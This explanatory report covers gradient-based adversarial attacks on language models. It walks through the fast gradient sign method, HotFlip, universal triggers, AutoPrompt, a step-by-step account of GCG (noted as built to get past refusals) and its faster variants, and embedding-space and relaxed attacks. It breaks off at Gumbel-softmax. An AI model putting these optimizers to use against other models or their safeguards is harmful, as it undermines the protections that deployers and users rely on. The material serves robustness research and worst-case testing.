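# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on large language models: how they work, how much accuracy they cost, and what access they need

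## What is a gradient-based attack, and what must the attacker be able to see?

A gradient-based adversarial attack on a large language model finds a small change to the input that makes the model answer wrongly. The attacker uses calculus to compute how the model's error would respond to a shift in each part of the input, then decides what to alter based on the result. The attack changes only the wording of the input, not the model or the correct answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies such attacks as evasion, which happens after training, and separates them from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training itself.

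Gradient-based attacks predate large language models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to find such examples for linear models and neural networks. Since 2023, many researchers have used gradients to get past language models' refusals, a different goal from causing wrong answers on ordinary tasks such as classifying a review or answering an exam question.

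### From a sentence to a loss

When a language model classifies a film review such as "The acting was superb" as positive or negative, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands of entries. A common word is often a single token, while a rare or misspelled one tends to break into several. Each token has a number, which the model receives in place of the letters and uses to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Training sets the values in this table along with the rest of the model's weights.

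From there on everything is arithmetic on vectors. The model's layers transform the embeddings and produce a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model that predicts the next token can also classify text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) place the sentence in a prompt that ends where the label should come, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.72 and "negative" 0.08 for the review above, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens (these numbers are invented). The model then correctly classifies the review as positive.

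The loss measures how far the model's output is from a chosen answer. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer, $L = -\ln p(y)$, where $y$ is the answer. When the probability of "positive" is 0.72, the loss for that answer is 0.33. If a change of wording lowered that probability to 0.15, the loss would rise to 1.90. For an answer several tokens long, the loss is the sum of the individual tokens' losses.

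The attacker raises the loss to try to change the model's answer, but a higher loss doesn't guarantee a different answer. If the probability of "positive" fell from 0.72 to 0.45 while that of "negative" rose to 0.30, the loss would more than double, to 0.80, and the model would still answer correctly.

Many experiments on text attacks use encoders such as BERT, which turn text into vectors instead of generating text. Developers make an encoder into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples, usually with a small output layer that gives one score per label. The path from tokens through embeddings to a loss is the same as in a generative model, so what follows applies to both.

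### One loss, two gradients

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each adjustable number. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. Training treats the model's weights as adjustable, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the numbers that represent the input.

Training adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$. The developer shows the model an example $x$ with its correct answer $y$, computes $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the model gives high probability to correct answers. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the numbers at the input instead. For text, these numbers are the embeddings, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to them make up the input gradient. *Adversarial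 Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, describes the attack as using the same backward calculation as training, but to adjust the input so that the loss goes up.

That calculation, called backpropagation, needs only one forward pass and one backward pass through the model to produce all the input derivatives. A prompt of 12 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, has 49,152 of them.

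### The fast gradient sign step

The simplest attack of this kind comes from image classification, where it needs no adaptation, because an image already is a list of numbers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

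Here $x$ is the original image as a vector of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the fixed weights, and $x'$ is the altered image. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and −1 if darkening it would. $\epsilon$ (epsilon) sets how far every pixel value moves.

The reason for taking the sign is that the attacker has a limit of $\epsilon$ on each pixel and wants the largest rise in loss within it. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately a straight-line function of the change:

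$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ is at its limit and has the same sign as its derivative. The size of the derivative affects how much the attacker gains from changing a pixel, but not which direction to change it in.

In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". They set $\epsilon$ to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The original and altered pictures look alike to a human eye.

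Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such small changes have a large effect. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have an average size of $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ at 0.007, the output rises by about 10.5. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel and shift the output by something like 0.03, so the attacker uses the gradient to choose directions whose effects add up.

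Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the argument to apply, and the step did work on them. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 97.6%. A perturbation that large is visible, but people can still read the digits.

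*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the one-step method is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation that would succeed. An attack is stronger if it takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no pixel ends up more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.

### Why a word cannot move by epsilon

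*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) explains that standard gradient methods do not apply directly to language models because the inputs are discrete tokens from a fixed list. An attacker can change a pixel value from 0.500 to 0.507 and still have a valid pixel value, but cannot make a similarly small change to a word such as "superb". Adding 0.007 to each number in the word's embedding gives a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary, so no typed text would produce it. Rounding that vector to the nearest real token usually gives "superb" again.

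The attacker has to make large changes to the model's input. Replacing "superb" with "terrific" changes thousands of numbers at once, most of them by far more than 0.007. The fast gradient sign step relies on a straight-line approximation that holds only near the starting point, so it gives only a rough estimate for a change this large, and the attacker needs to run the model on the new text to find out whether the loss rose. Spelling changes add another complication, which *Evasion Attacks* (2026) mentions as the sensitivity of language to tokenization. Changing one letter can split a single token into three, so the new text has more vectors than the text for which the attacker computed the gradient.

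Small edits to text can also change its meaning. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after a pixel brightens by one part in 255, but replacing "superb" with "awful" can reverse the correct answer. A model that then changes its answer has not made an error. Text attacks therefore need limits on what the attacker may change, and the choice of limit has a large effect on the results.

Researchers can still use the gradient in two ways. The first is to rank possible replacements by gradient. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) cites HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) as an early example. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), now the most common method for large models, uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then tests them by running the model. The second way is to alter the embeddings directly, as an image attack alters pixels, and either convert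 the result back to real text in a separate step or leave it unconverted.

### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

The fast gradient sign step as written above is untargeted: it pushes the loss on the correct answer up and accepts whatever wrong answer results. A targeted attack aims at one wrong answer that the attacker has picked in advance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two formulas side by side, and the targeted one differs in two places:

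$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

The chosen answer $t$ replaces the correct answer $y$, and the plus becomes a minus because the attacker now wants to lower the loss. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks hardly matters for the film review, because with two labels there is only one wrong answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an untargeted attacker can use whichever of the three wrong answers is easiest to reach, while a targeted attacker needs $t$ specifically, so success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable.

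The untargeted version can fail when the model writes its answer freely, because a right answer can be phrased in many ways and raising the loss on one phrasing leaves the others open. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the attacker lowers the probability of "Charles" as the first token, the model may begin with "Darwin" instead. Using a fixed target string avoids this problem, even when the attacker does not care which wrong answer the model gives. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, wanted models to give answers that the provided documents did not support. Their version of GCG reworded each question to make the same string, "Unable to answer", more probable.

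### What the attacker can see

So far we have assumed that the attacker can compute the input gradient. This requires the model's weights, because backpropagation uses them at every layer as it passes derivatives back from the output. Without the weights, what an attacker can do depends on how much of the model's output they can see.

| Access | What the attacker sees | Who typically has it | What it permits |
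|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights, and so the input gradient and every output probability | The model's developer; anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights | Token swaps chosen by gradient; gradient steps on embeddings |
| Score access (gray-box) | Probabilities or confidence values for outputs, but no weights or gradients | Users of a paid interface that returns log probabilities; users of a classification service that reports its confidence | Trying changes and keeping those that lower the correct answer's probability; estimating slopes from differences between scores |
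| Answer-only access (black-box) | The text or label that the model returns | Users of a chatbot or of an application built on a model | Trying changes or rewordings and checking whether the answer turns wrong |
| Transfer | The weights of a different model, the surrogate; nothing of the target is necessary while building the attack | Anyone who can run a public model and send text to the target | A gradient attack on the surrogate, then the same text on the target |

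The first three rows are nested levels of access, since an attacker who has the weights can also see the scores and the answers. Transfer doesn't fit this order because it combines white-box access to one model with as little as a single submission to another. Its success depends on how far the two models share weaknesses. Some attackers first query the target to train a surrogate that imitates it.

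Seeing only the model's answers, and not its scores, hinders the attacker more than the table may suggest. In the film-review example, one change of wording lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.72 to 0.45 without changing the verdict. An attacker with score access sees that drop, keeps the change and builds on it. An attacker who sees only the answer gets "positive" both times and learns almost nothing.

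The names for these levels vary from paper to paper. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, although a gradient attack needs only the weights. Their gray-box category covers everything between full and minimal knowledge. It includes an attacker who knows the weights but not the training data, and who can therefore compute the exact input gradient. It also includes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and who therefore cannot compute that gradient.

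The term "black-box" causes the most confusion because papers define it differently. Vassilev and colleagues apply it both to attacks that use confidence scores ("score-based") and to attacks that use only final labels ("decision-based"). Sharma and colleagues use it only for attackers who see just the output, and call those who see the model's scores "gray-box". *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes the black-box attacker as someone who builds a copy of the model from its answers and attacks the copy, which is a form of transfer. The term can therefore refer to any of the last three rows of the table, and a "black-box success rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which one applies. From here on, this report uses "score access" and "answer-only access" as separate terms, whatever word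 a given paper uses.

White-box results matter even for models whose weights are secret. The main reason to study white-box attacks, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is that they test a system against the worst case. A developer can run such a test on its own model before release, and secret weights can still leak.

### Three measures of damage

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. An attacker then alters the questions, and the model answers 60 correctly, all of them among the original 80. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model answers correctly, is 80%. Accuracy under attack is 60%. The attack success rate counts only the 80 questions that the model first answered correctly, because the attack did not cause the other errors. The model got 20 of those 80 wrong after the attack, so the rate is 25%.

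The same result can thus appear as a loss of 20 points, as a success rate of 25% or as an error rate of 40%, and all three are accurate. When no question goes from wrong to right, two of the measures fix the third:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The condition matters because altering a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck. Inkawhich's tutorial avoids this by not attacking items the model already gets wrong and counting them as errors throughout. Accuracy under attack depends on the size of the perturbation, so it can only be interpreted when that size is given. The tutorial's small digit classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.1%, which the fast gradient sign step lowers to 87.4% with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, 48.6% at 0.2 and 14.1% at 0.3. The attack's success rates are therefore about 12%, 51% and 86%.

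A success rate means little without the clean accuracy. An attack that lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 76% and another's from 50% to 40% has a 20% success rate against both, but the first model is still right nearly twice as often as the second. Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack used. A better search might spoil answers that this one could not, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack within the same rules. Accuracy under attack can even fall below the level of random guessing. One of the simple classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on images of the ten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, while random guessing would have got about 90% wrong.

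## How does the gradient choose which token to change?

To attack the review "The acting was superb" without a gradient, an attacker could replace "superb" with every other token in turn, run the model on each version and keep the one with the highest loss on the correct answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that takes about 32,000 runs for a single word. The input gradient lets the attacker skip nearly all of them. It gives the slope of the loss at the current embedding, which the attacker can use to estimate how the loss would change if another token replaced "superb".

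### A token as a list of zeros and a single one

Taking a derivative requires a number that can vary smoothly, and a token's number in the vocabulary can't. Tokens 4,102 and 4,103 are next to each other in a list but usually have nothing else in common. Attackers therefore write the token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 in the entry for every other token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary contained only "superb", "terrific", "stunning" and "sublime", in that order, "superb" would be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "stunning" would be (0, 0, 1, 0).

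A model normally finds an embedding by looking up a row of its table, and a lookup has no derivative. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, a paper on finding texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, explain why this is no obstacle. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the whole table gives the same row, because the zeros cancel every other row, and multiplication does have a derivative. With $o_v$ for the one-hot entry of token $v$ and $e_v$ for that token's embedding, the embedding at a given position is

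$$e = \sum_v o_v \, e_v$$

and the chain rule gives a derivative for each entry:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_v} = e_v \cdot \nabla_e L$$

Here $\nabla_e L$ is the input gradient at that position, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes out this step for GCG. This step gives every token in the vocabulary a derivative at every position, including tokens that are not in the text.

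A swap changes two entries of the one-hot vector. The old token's entry falls from 1 to 0, and the new token's entry rises from 0 to 1. If the loss were a straight-line function of these entries, it would change by the new token's derivative minus the old token's:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_{\text{new}}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_{\text{old}}} = (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

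This is the first-order estimate of the effect of swapping one token for another. The fast gradient sign method uses the same approximation for changes to pixels. Here, the change is a jump from one real token's embedding to another's.

### A worked example with two numbers per token

Suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of several thousand, and the attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct answer, "positive". The embedding of "superb" is (0.2, 0.5), and the input gradient at its position is (0.8, −0.3). Increasing the first number or decreasing the second would therefore raise the loss. The numbers in the table are invented.

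| Candidate | Embedding | Change from "superb" | Estimated change in loss | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrific | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, −0.4) | +0.68 | +0.15 |
| stunning | (0.3, −0.6) | (0.1, −1.1) | +0.41 | +0.62 |
| sublime | (−0.5, 0.4) | (−0.7, −0.1) | −0.53 | not run |

For "terrific", the estimate is 0.7 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68. The estimate for "sublime" is negative, so the attacker drops it without running the model. Of the two remaining words, "terrific" has the higher estimate.

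The last column shows the result of running the model with each word. "Stunning" works much better than "terrific". If the loss started at 0.33, as in the earlier example, "stunning" raises it to 0.95 and lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.72 to 0.39, while "terrific" lowers the probability only to 0.62. The estimate was wrong because the straight-line approximation holds only near the embedding of "superb". An attacker who relied on it alone would have chosen the wrong word, but without it they would have had to run the model on "sublime" and, with a real vocabulary, on thousands of other poor candidates. Practical methods therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist, then run the model on the shortlisted tokens to choose one.

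Many implementations leave out the old token's dot product. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on planting misleading documents where a model will retrieve them, points out that this term is the same for all candidates at one position, so ranking by the new token's dot product is enough. In the example, the dot products of the gradient with the embeddings are 0.01 for the old token, "superb", 0.69 for "terrific", 0.42 for "stunning" and −0.52 for "sublime". Subtracting 0.01 from each of the other three gives the estimates in the table but does not change their order. To compare replacing "superb" with replacing "acting", however, the attacker has to include the old token's term, because it differs between the two positions.

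### One backward pass for the whole vocabulary

Backpropagation returns the input gradient for all positions at once. The attacker scores every possible swap by multiplying the embedding table by these gradients. This produces a grid with a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each text position. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, the grid has 640,000 entries.

Filling the grid takes little computation. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, each entry takes 4,096 multiplications, and the whole grid takes about 2.6 billion. A model with seven billion weights needs roughly seven billion multiplications to process a single token. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, computed all the dot products by brute force and found that this took less computation than a forward pass for every model they considered, even though those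 models were far smaller than today's.

### From single characters to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the swap estimate for a news classifier that reads text character by character, so the alphabet serves as its vocabulary. The basic operation, a flip, replaces one character with another. In one example, changing the last letter of one word changed the classifier's label for a news item from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence).

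HotFlip also handles insertions and deletions by treating each as a series of flips. Inserting a letter into a word moves every later letter one place to the right, so the estimate adds up the effects of the changes at all those places. A long series of flips would tend to get a large total just because it changes more characters, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate by the Euclidean length of the change vector. This length is $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips, since each flip changes two one-hot entries by 1.

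An attack often needs more than one flip, and the estimates for several flips can't simply be added together, because the first flip changes the gradient for the next. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each flip. It also uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step rather than only the most promising one. For a beam of width $b$ and $r$ flips, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every flip at every step would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$. With 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is 14,000 times as many forward passes.

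The same mathematics works for whole words, but swapping a word is more likely than misspelling it to change the correct answer, so the choice of word needs restrictions. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace function words such as "the". The gradient could rank the whole vocabulary, but few words met these rules. With one or two swaps, they found adversarial versions of only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had got right.

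Wallace and colleagues left the input intact and looked for a short string of tokens, a trigger, that causes the same wrong answer when placed in front of any input in a dataset. The search starts with a trigger that repeats a neutral word such as "the". At each step, the attacker places the trigger in front of a batch of reviews, averages the gradient over the batch, and replaces the trigger's tokens to lower the loss on a chosen wrong label. Because the attack is targeted, the best candidates are now those with the most negative estimated change in loss. For each position, the search measures the actual loss of the top few candidates on the batch before deciding which to keep. Wallace and colleagues barred words that express sentiment, since otherwise the search could simply put "amazing" in front of a negative review.

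The same search can also help a model. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for added tokens that made the *correct* label more probable, to find out what a language model had already learned. For one position at a time, AutoPrompt shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, 10 or 100 of them in the sentiment experiments, and runs the model with each. The added words made no sense to a human reader, but with the resulting prompt the encoder RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film-review sentences correctly without further training, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that Shin and colleagues had written by hand.

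Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which they describe as a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt compares replacement tokens at one position per step, while GCG draws candidates from all positions and chooses the replacement with the lowest measured loss. With the same number of model runs per step, GCG made the chat model Vicuna-7B produce a chosen string exactly in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. Much of the gap may arise because AutoPrompt uses the whole step on one position even when the token there is already a good one.

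### GCG step by step, with a wrong answer as its target

Zou and colleagues built GCG to get past refusals, and most later work on speeding it up also tested it on refusals, but the search works with any target text. Suppose the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, with the options A (Venus), B (Mercury), C (Mars) and D (Earth). The model correctly answers B, but the attacker wants it to answer A. The attacker leaves the question unchanged and adds 20 placeholder tokens after it, such as exclamation marks. The attacker then tries to lower the loss, $-\ln p(\text{A})$, which starts at 3.00 if the model initially gives A a probability of 0.05.

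1. The attacker runs the model forward and backward once on the current text. This gives the input gradient at the 20 positions and, through the dot products, an estimate for each of the 640,000 swaps.
2. For each position, the attacker keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative values. These make up a pool of 20 × 256 = 5,120 promising swaps.
3. The attacker draws 512 candidates at random from the pool, choosing a position and then one of that position's 256 tokens. Each candidate is the current text with a single token replaced.
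4. The attacker runs the model on all 512 candidates and records the true loss of each.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current text, and the attacker returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the model answers A or after a set number of steps, which was 500 in the experiments of Zou and colleagues. In the algorithm as they wrote it, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current text even if it is worse, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

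The gradient lets the attacker run the model on only 512 of the 640,000 possible swaps at each step, or one in every 1,250. All 500 steps together take 256,000 runs on candidates, less than half of what a single step would take if the attacker tried every swap. However, the attack may miss the best swap, which may have a poor estimate and never reach the pool, or may reach the pool but not be drawn for testing. Even finding the best single swap at every step wouldn't guarantee the best final text, because some pairs of tokens work only together. There are about 190 billion ways to change two of the 20 tokens at once, far too many to test.

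The attacker can apply the same loop to the words of the question itself, as Sharma and colleagues did, because the algorithm only needs a list of positions that may change. To find one string that works on many questions, the attacker sums the gradients and the losses over all of them. Zou and colleagues found it better to start with one question and add the next only once the string worked on all the earlier ones.

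The search works on token numbers, but most users of a model can only send it text. When the attacker converts the result to text and a tokenizer splits it again, the tokens may differ from the original ones, and the model then receives an input that the attacker never tested. Careful implementations discard candidates whose tokens change in this conversion.

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) tested how often such a search can make a model reproduce an arbitrary harmless sentence word for word, using GCG with 20 tokens and 1,000 steps. Vicuna-7B reproduced 66% of opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 40% of news headlines and 35% of first sentences from corporate emails. Across all target texts, the search succeeded for 91% of those with at most 10 tokens and for fewer than 20% of those with more than 22. This is encouraging for an attacker who wants a wrong answer, because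 that answer may be a single letter. However, Cherepanova and Zou built nonsense prompts from scratch, whereas the planet question stays in the prompt and keeps making B more likely. Their prompts were also fragile, as removing one token brought the success rate below 20%.

### What later versions changed

GCG picks which of the 20 positions to change with equal probability, although the gradient contains information about which current tokens are hurting the attack. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed GCG through 1,000 steps and noticed that the swaps with the lowest loss usually replaced tokens whose own derivative was positive. The swap formula explains this pattern, because it estimates the change in loss as the new token's derivative minus the old one's. A large positive derivative for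 the old token therefore lowers the estimated loss for any replacement at that position. The old token's derivative is the same for every candidate at one position, so it doesn't affect how the attacker ranks them.

Their version, MAGIC, only changes tokens with a positive derivative. It also changes several at once. If $j$ positions qualify, each candidate text replaces about $\sqrt{j}$ of them, so 9 eligible positions give 3 swaps. The estimates are less reliable for simultaneous swaps than for single ones, but the attacker still measures the loss of each complete candidate and so chooses a bad combination only if the others are worse. Together, the two changes made the attack up to 1.5 times as fast.

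The 512 forward passes in every step take even more time. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured 9.2 seconds per step for Llama-2-7B-Chat on one data-centre graphics processor, or about 77 minutes for 500 steps. They reduced this by first computing a loss for all 512 candidates with a much smaller model, GPT-2, then running the large model only on the candidates with the lowest loss.

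The difficulty is knowing how far to trust the small model, which may rank the candidates quite differently. Zhao and colleagues check this anew at every step. They run both models on a small random sample of the candidates, compare the two rankings, and express the agreement as a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The large model then tests

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,B}{R}$$

further candidates, where $B$ is the original 512 and $R$ is a setting that the attacker chooses. With $R$ at 8 and an agreement of 0.75, that leaves 16 candidates. With no agreement at all, it leaves 64. A step for Llama-2-7B-Chat took 2.6 seconds instead of 9.2, or 22 minutes for the whole attack. The idea does not depend on the kind of target. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to AutoPrompt, on sentiment and on whether one sentence follows from another, the search ran 1.8 times as fast.

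Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) cut out the backward pass instead in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They trained a simple linear formula to predict the input gradient from numbers the model computes partway through its forward pass. The attacker uses the predicted gradient to make the shortlist, then tests the candidates on the model as before. Their version of GCG ran roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast with about the same success rate, in searches of around five to ten seconds per prompt. Skipping one backward pass would save much less with 512 candidates to test at every step. The method reduces the computation in a white-box attack but still requires white-box access, because the attacker needs real gradients to train the formula and may have to retrain it for another model or kind of prompt.

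The estimate can also favor a token because its embedding is far away. It is a dot product, so a long change in a mediocre direction can score higher than a short change in the right direction. If the worked example had a fourth candidate, "dazzling", with the embedding (2.2, 2.5), the change from "superb" would be (2.0, 2.0) and the estimated effect would be 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, higher than the 0.68 for "terrific". Yet the change to "terrific" points almost exactly along the gradient, with a cosine of 0.99, while the cosine for "dazzling" is only 0.41. "Dazzling" scores higher because its embedding is 2.8 units away instead of 0.8, and the straight-line approximation is less reliable over a longer distance.

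Xu and colleagues therefore consider direction and size separately. For each position, their method first keeps the tokens whose change has the highest cosine with the desired direction. It then samples from these at random, favoring tokens with larger estimated effects. They report that this raised success rates and reduced the number of steps. But it is still a rule of thumb. In the worked example, "stunning" has a cosine of 0.43, so a strict filter on direction would remove the word that did the most damage when the attacker ran the model.

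None of these changes prevents the search from getting stuck. GCG changes one token at a time, so it can reach a text that no single swap improves, even though much better texts exist. Cardoso and colleagues, who also found the gradient's ranking noisy, ran GCG several times from identical starting texts and got clearly different results, because the random draws sent the runs along different paths. The starting text also mattered, and text written by a language model did better than random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Their own method starts with a beam search that uses no gradients, then improves several separate groups of texts in parallel so that one early success does not displace the rest.

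In *Claudini* (2026), AI research agents with access to more than 30 published attack methods designed stronger optimizers in this family, mostly by recombining and retuning known ideas.

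## Can the attack work on continuous vectors instead of tokens?

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token substitutions, because its text has to consist of real tokens after every step. An attacker can drop that requirement and let the input vary continuously, as pixel values do. One way is to alter the embeddings directly, which produces an input that a person couldn't type. The other is to assign probabilities to the possible tokens at each position, adjust those probabilities by gradient, and convert the result back into text that a person could type.

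### Moving the embeddings

The fast gradient sign step works on embeddings the same way it does on pixels. In the earlier example, "superb" had the embedding (0.2, 0.5) and the input gradient was (0.8, −0.3). With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the embedding becomes (0.25, 0.45), and the estimated rise in loss is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.055. The rise can be much larger in real embeddings, which have thousands of numbers instead of two.

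The stronger, many-step version carries over too, with $\alpha$ as the size of each step and $e_0$ as the original embedding:

$$e_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[e_0-\epsilon,\; e_0+\epsilon]}\big(e_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_e L(e_t))\big)$$

This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). "Projection" means moving a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, three steps in the same direction would change a number by 0.06, and the clip would reduce that change to 0.05.

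How tightly a bound of 0.05 limits the attack depends on the size of the model's embedding values. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, give a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the values in one eight-billion-weight model's embedding table, so a shift of 0.05 would exceed most of the original values. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) instead sets the bound as a percentage of the embedding space. Its attack uses the clipped update on reasoning questions and changes only the question's embeddings. The attack aims to make the model reason wrongly but still give the right answer, so accuracy under attack would not measure this damage.

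### Readable weights are not enough

An embedding attack needs both the model's weights and a way to feed vectors to the model. An ordinary text interface accepts only text, and the provider's software looks up the embeddings itself. For example, if a company runs a public model behind a chat window, an attacker can download the same weights and find a vector that reliably produces a wrong answer, but can't enter that vector into the chat.

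Anyone who can insert vectors into a running model therefore usually controls that copy already, so the attack serves mainly as a worst-case test. Models that accept images are a partial exception among deployed systems. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models take continuous input by design, which makes this kind of attack more practical against them.

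Methods that search over vectors but output text need vector input only during the search. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework that gives many text attacks a common interface, lists "embedding inputs and gradients" as the requirement for two such methods and "token inputs and gradients" for GCG. The attacker can run the vector search on a private copy of the model, then type the resulting text into any text interface.

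### Mixing tokens

A relaxation replaces the single 1 in a token's one-hot vector with any set of numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The position then holds a mixture of tokens, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings:

$$e(\pi) = \sum_v \pi_v \, e_v$$

In the earlier example, a mixture of 60% "superb", 10% "terrific" and 30% "stunning" gives the vector (0.30, 0.13), which doesn't match any real token's embedding. With three tokens, the possible mixtures form a triangle with a real token at each corner. With 32,000 tokens, they form a higher-dimensional version of the triangle, called the probability simplex.

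The derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi_v$ is $e_v \cdot \nabla_e L$, the same number that GCG uses to rank swaps. GCG jumps from one corner to another and must run the model on hundreds of candidates to see which jump worked. With a relaxation, the attacker moves a short distance in a good direction, at all positions at once, after a single forward and backward pass. The difficulty is staying inside the simplex and returning to a corner at the end, which the three methods below handle differently. In each, the attacker wants to lower the loss, which could be the loss on a chosen wrong answer.

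### Sampling with Gumbel-softmax

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles et al., 2021) introduced GBDA, which searches for a distribution of adversarial texts instead of a single text. GBDA keeps a table $\Theta$ with one adjustable number for every vocabulary token at every position. Softmax turns each position's numbers into probabilities, and drawing one token per position gives a text. The attack adjusts the numbers to give texts drawn this way a low average loss.

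Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing event and has no derivative. Guo and colleagues replaced the draw with a smooth imitation called Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

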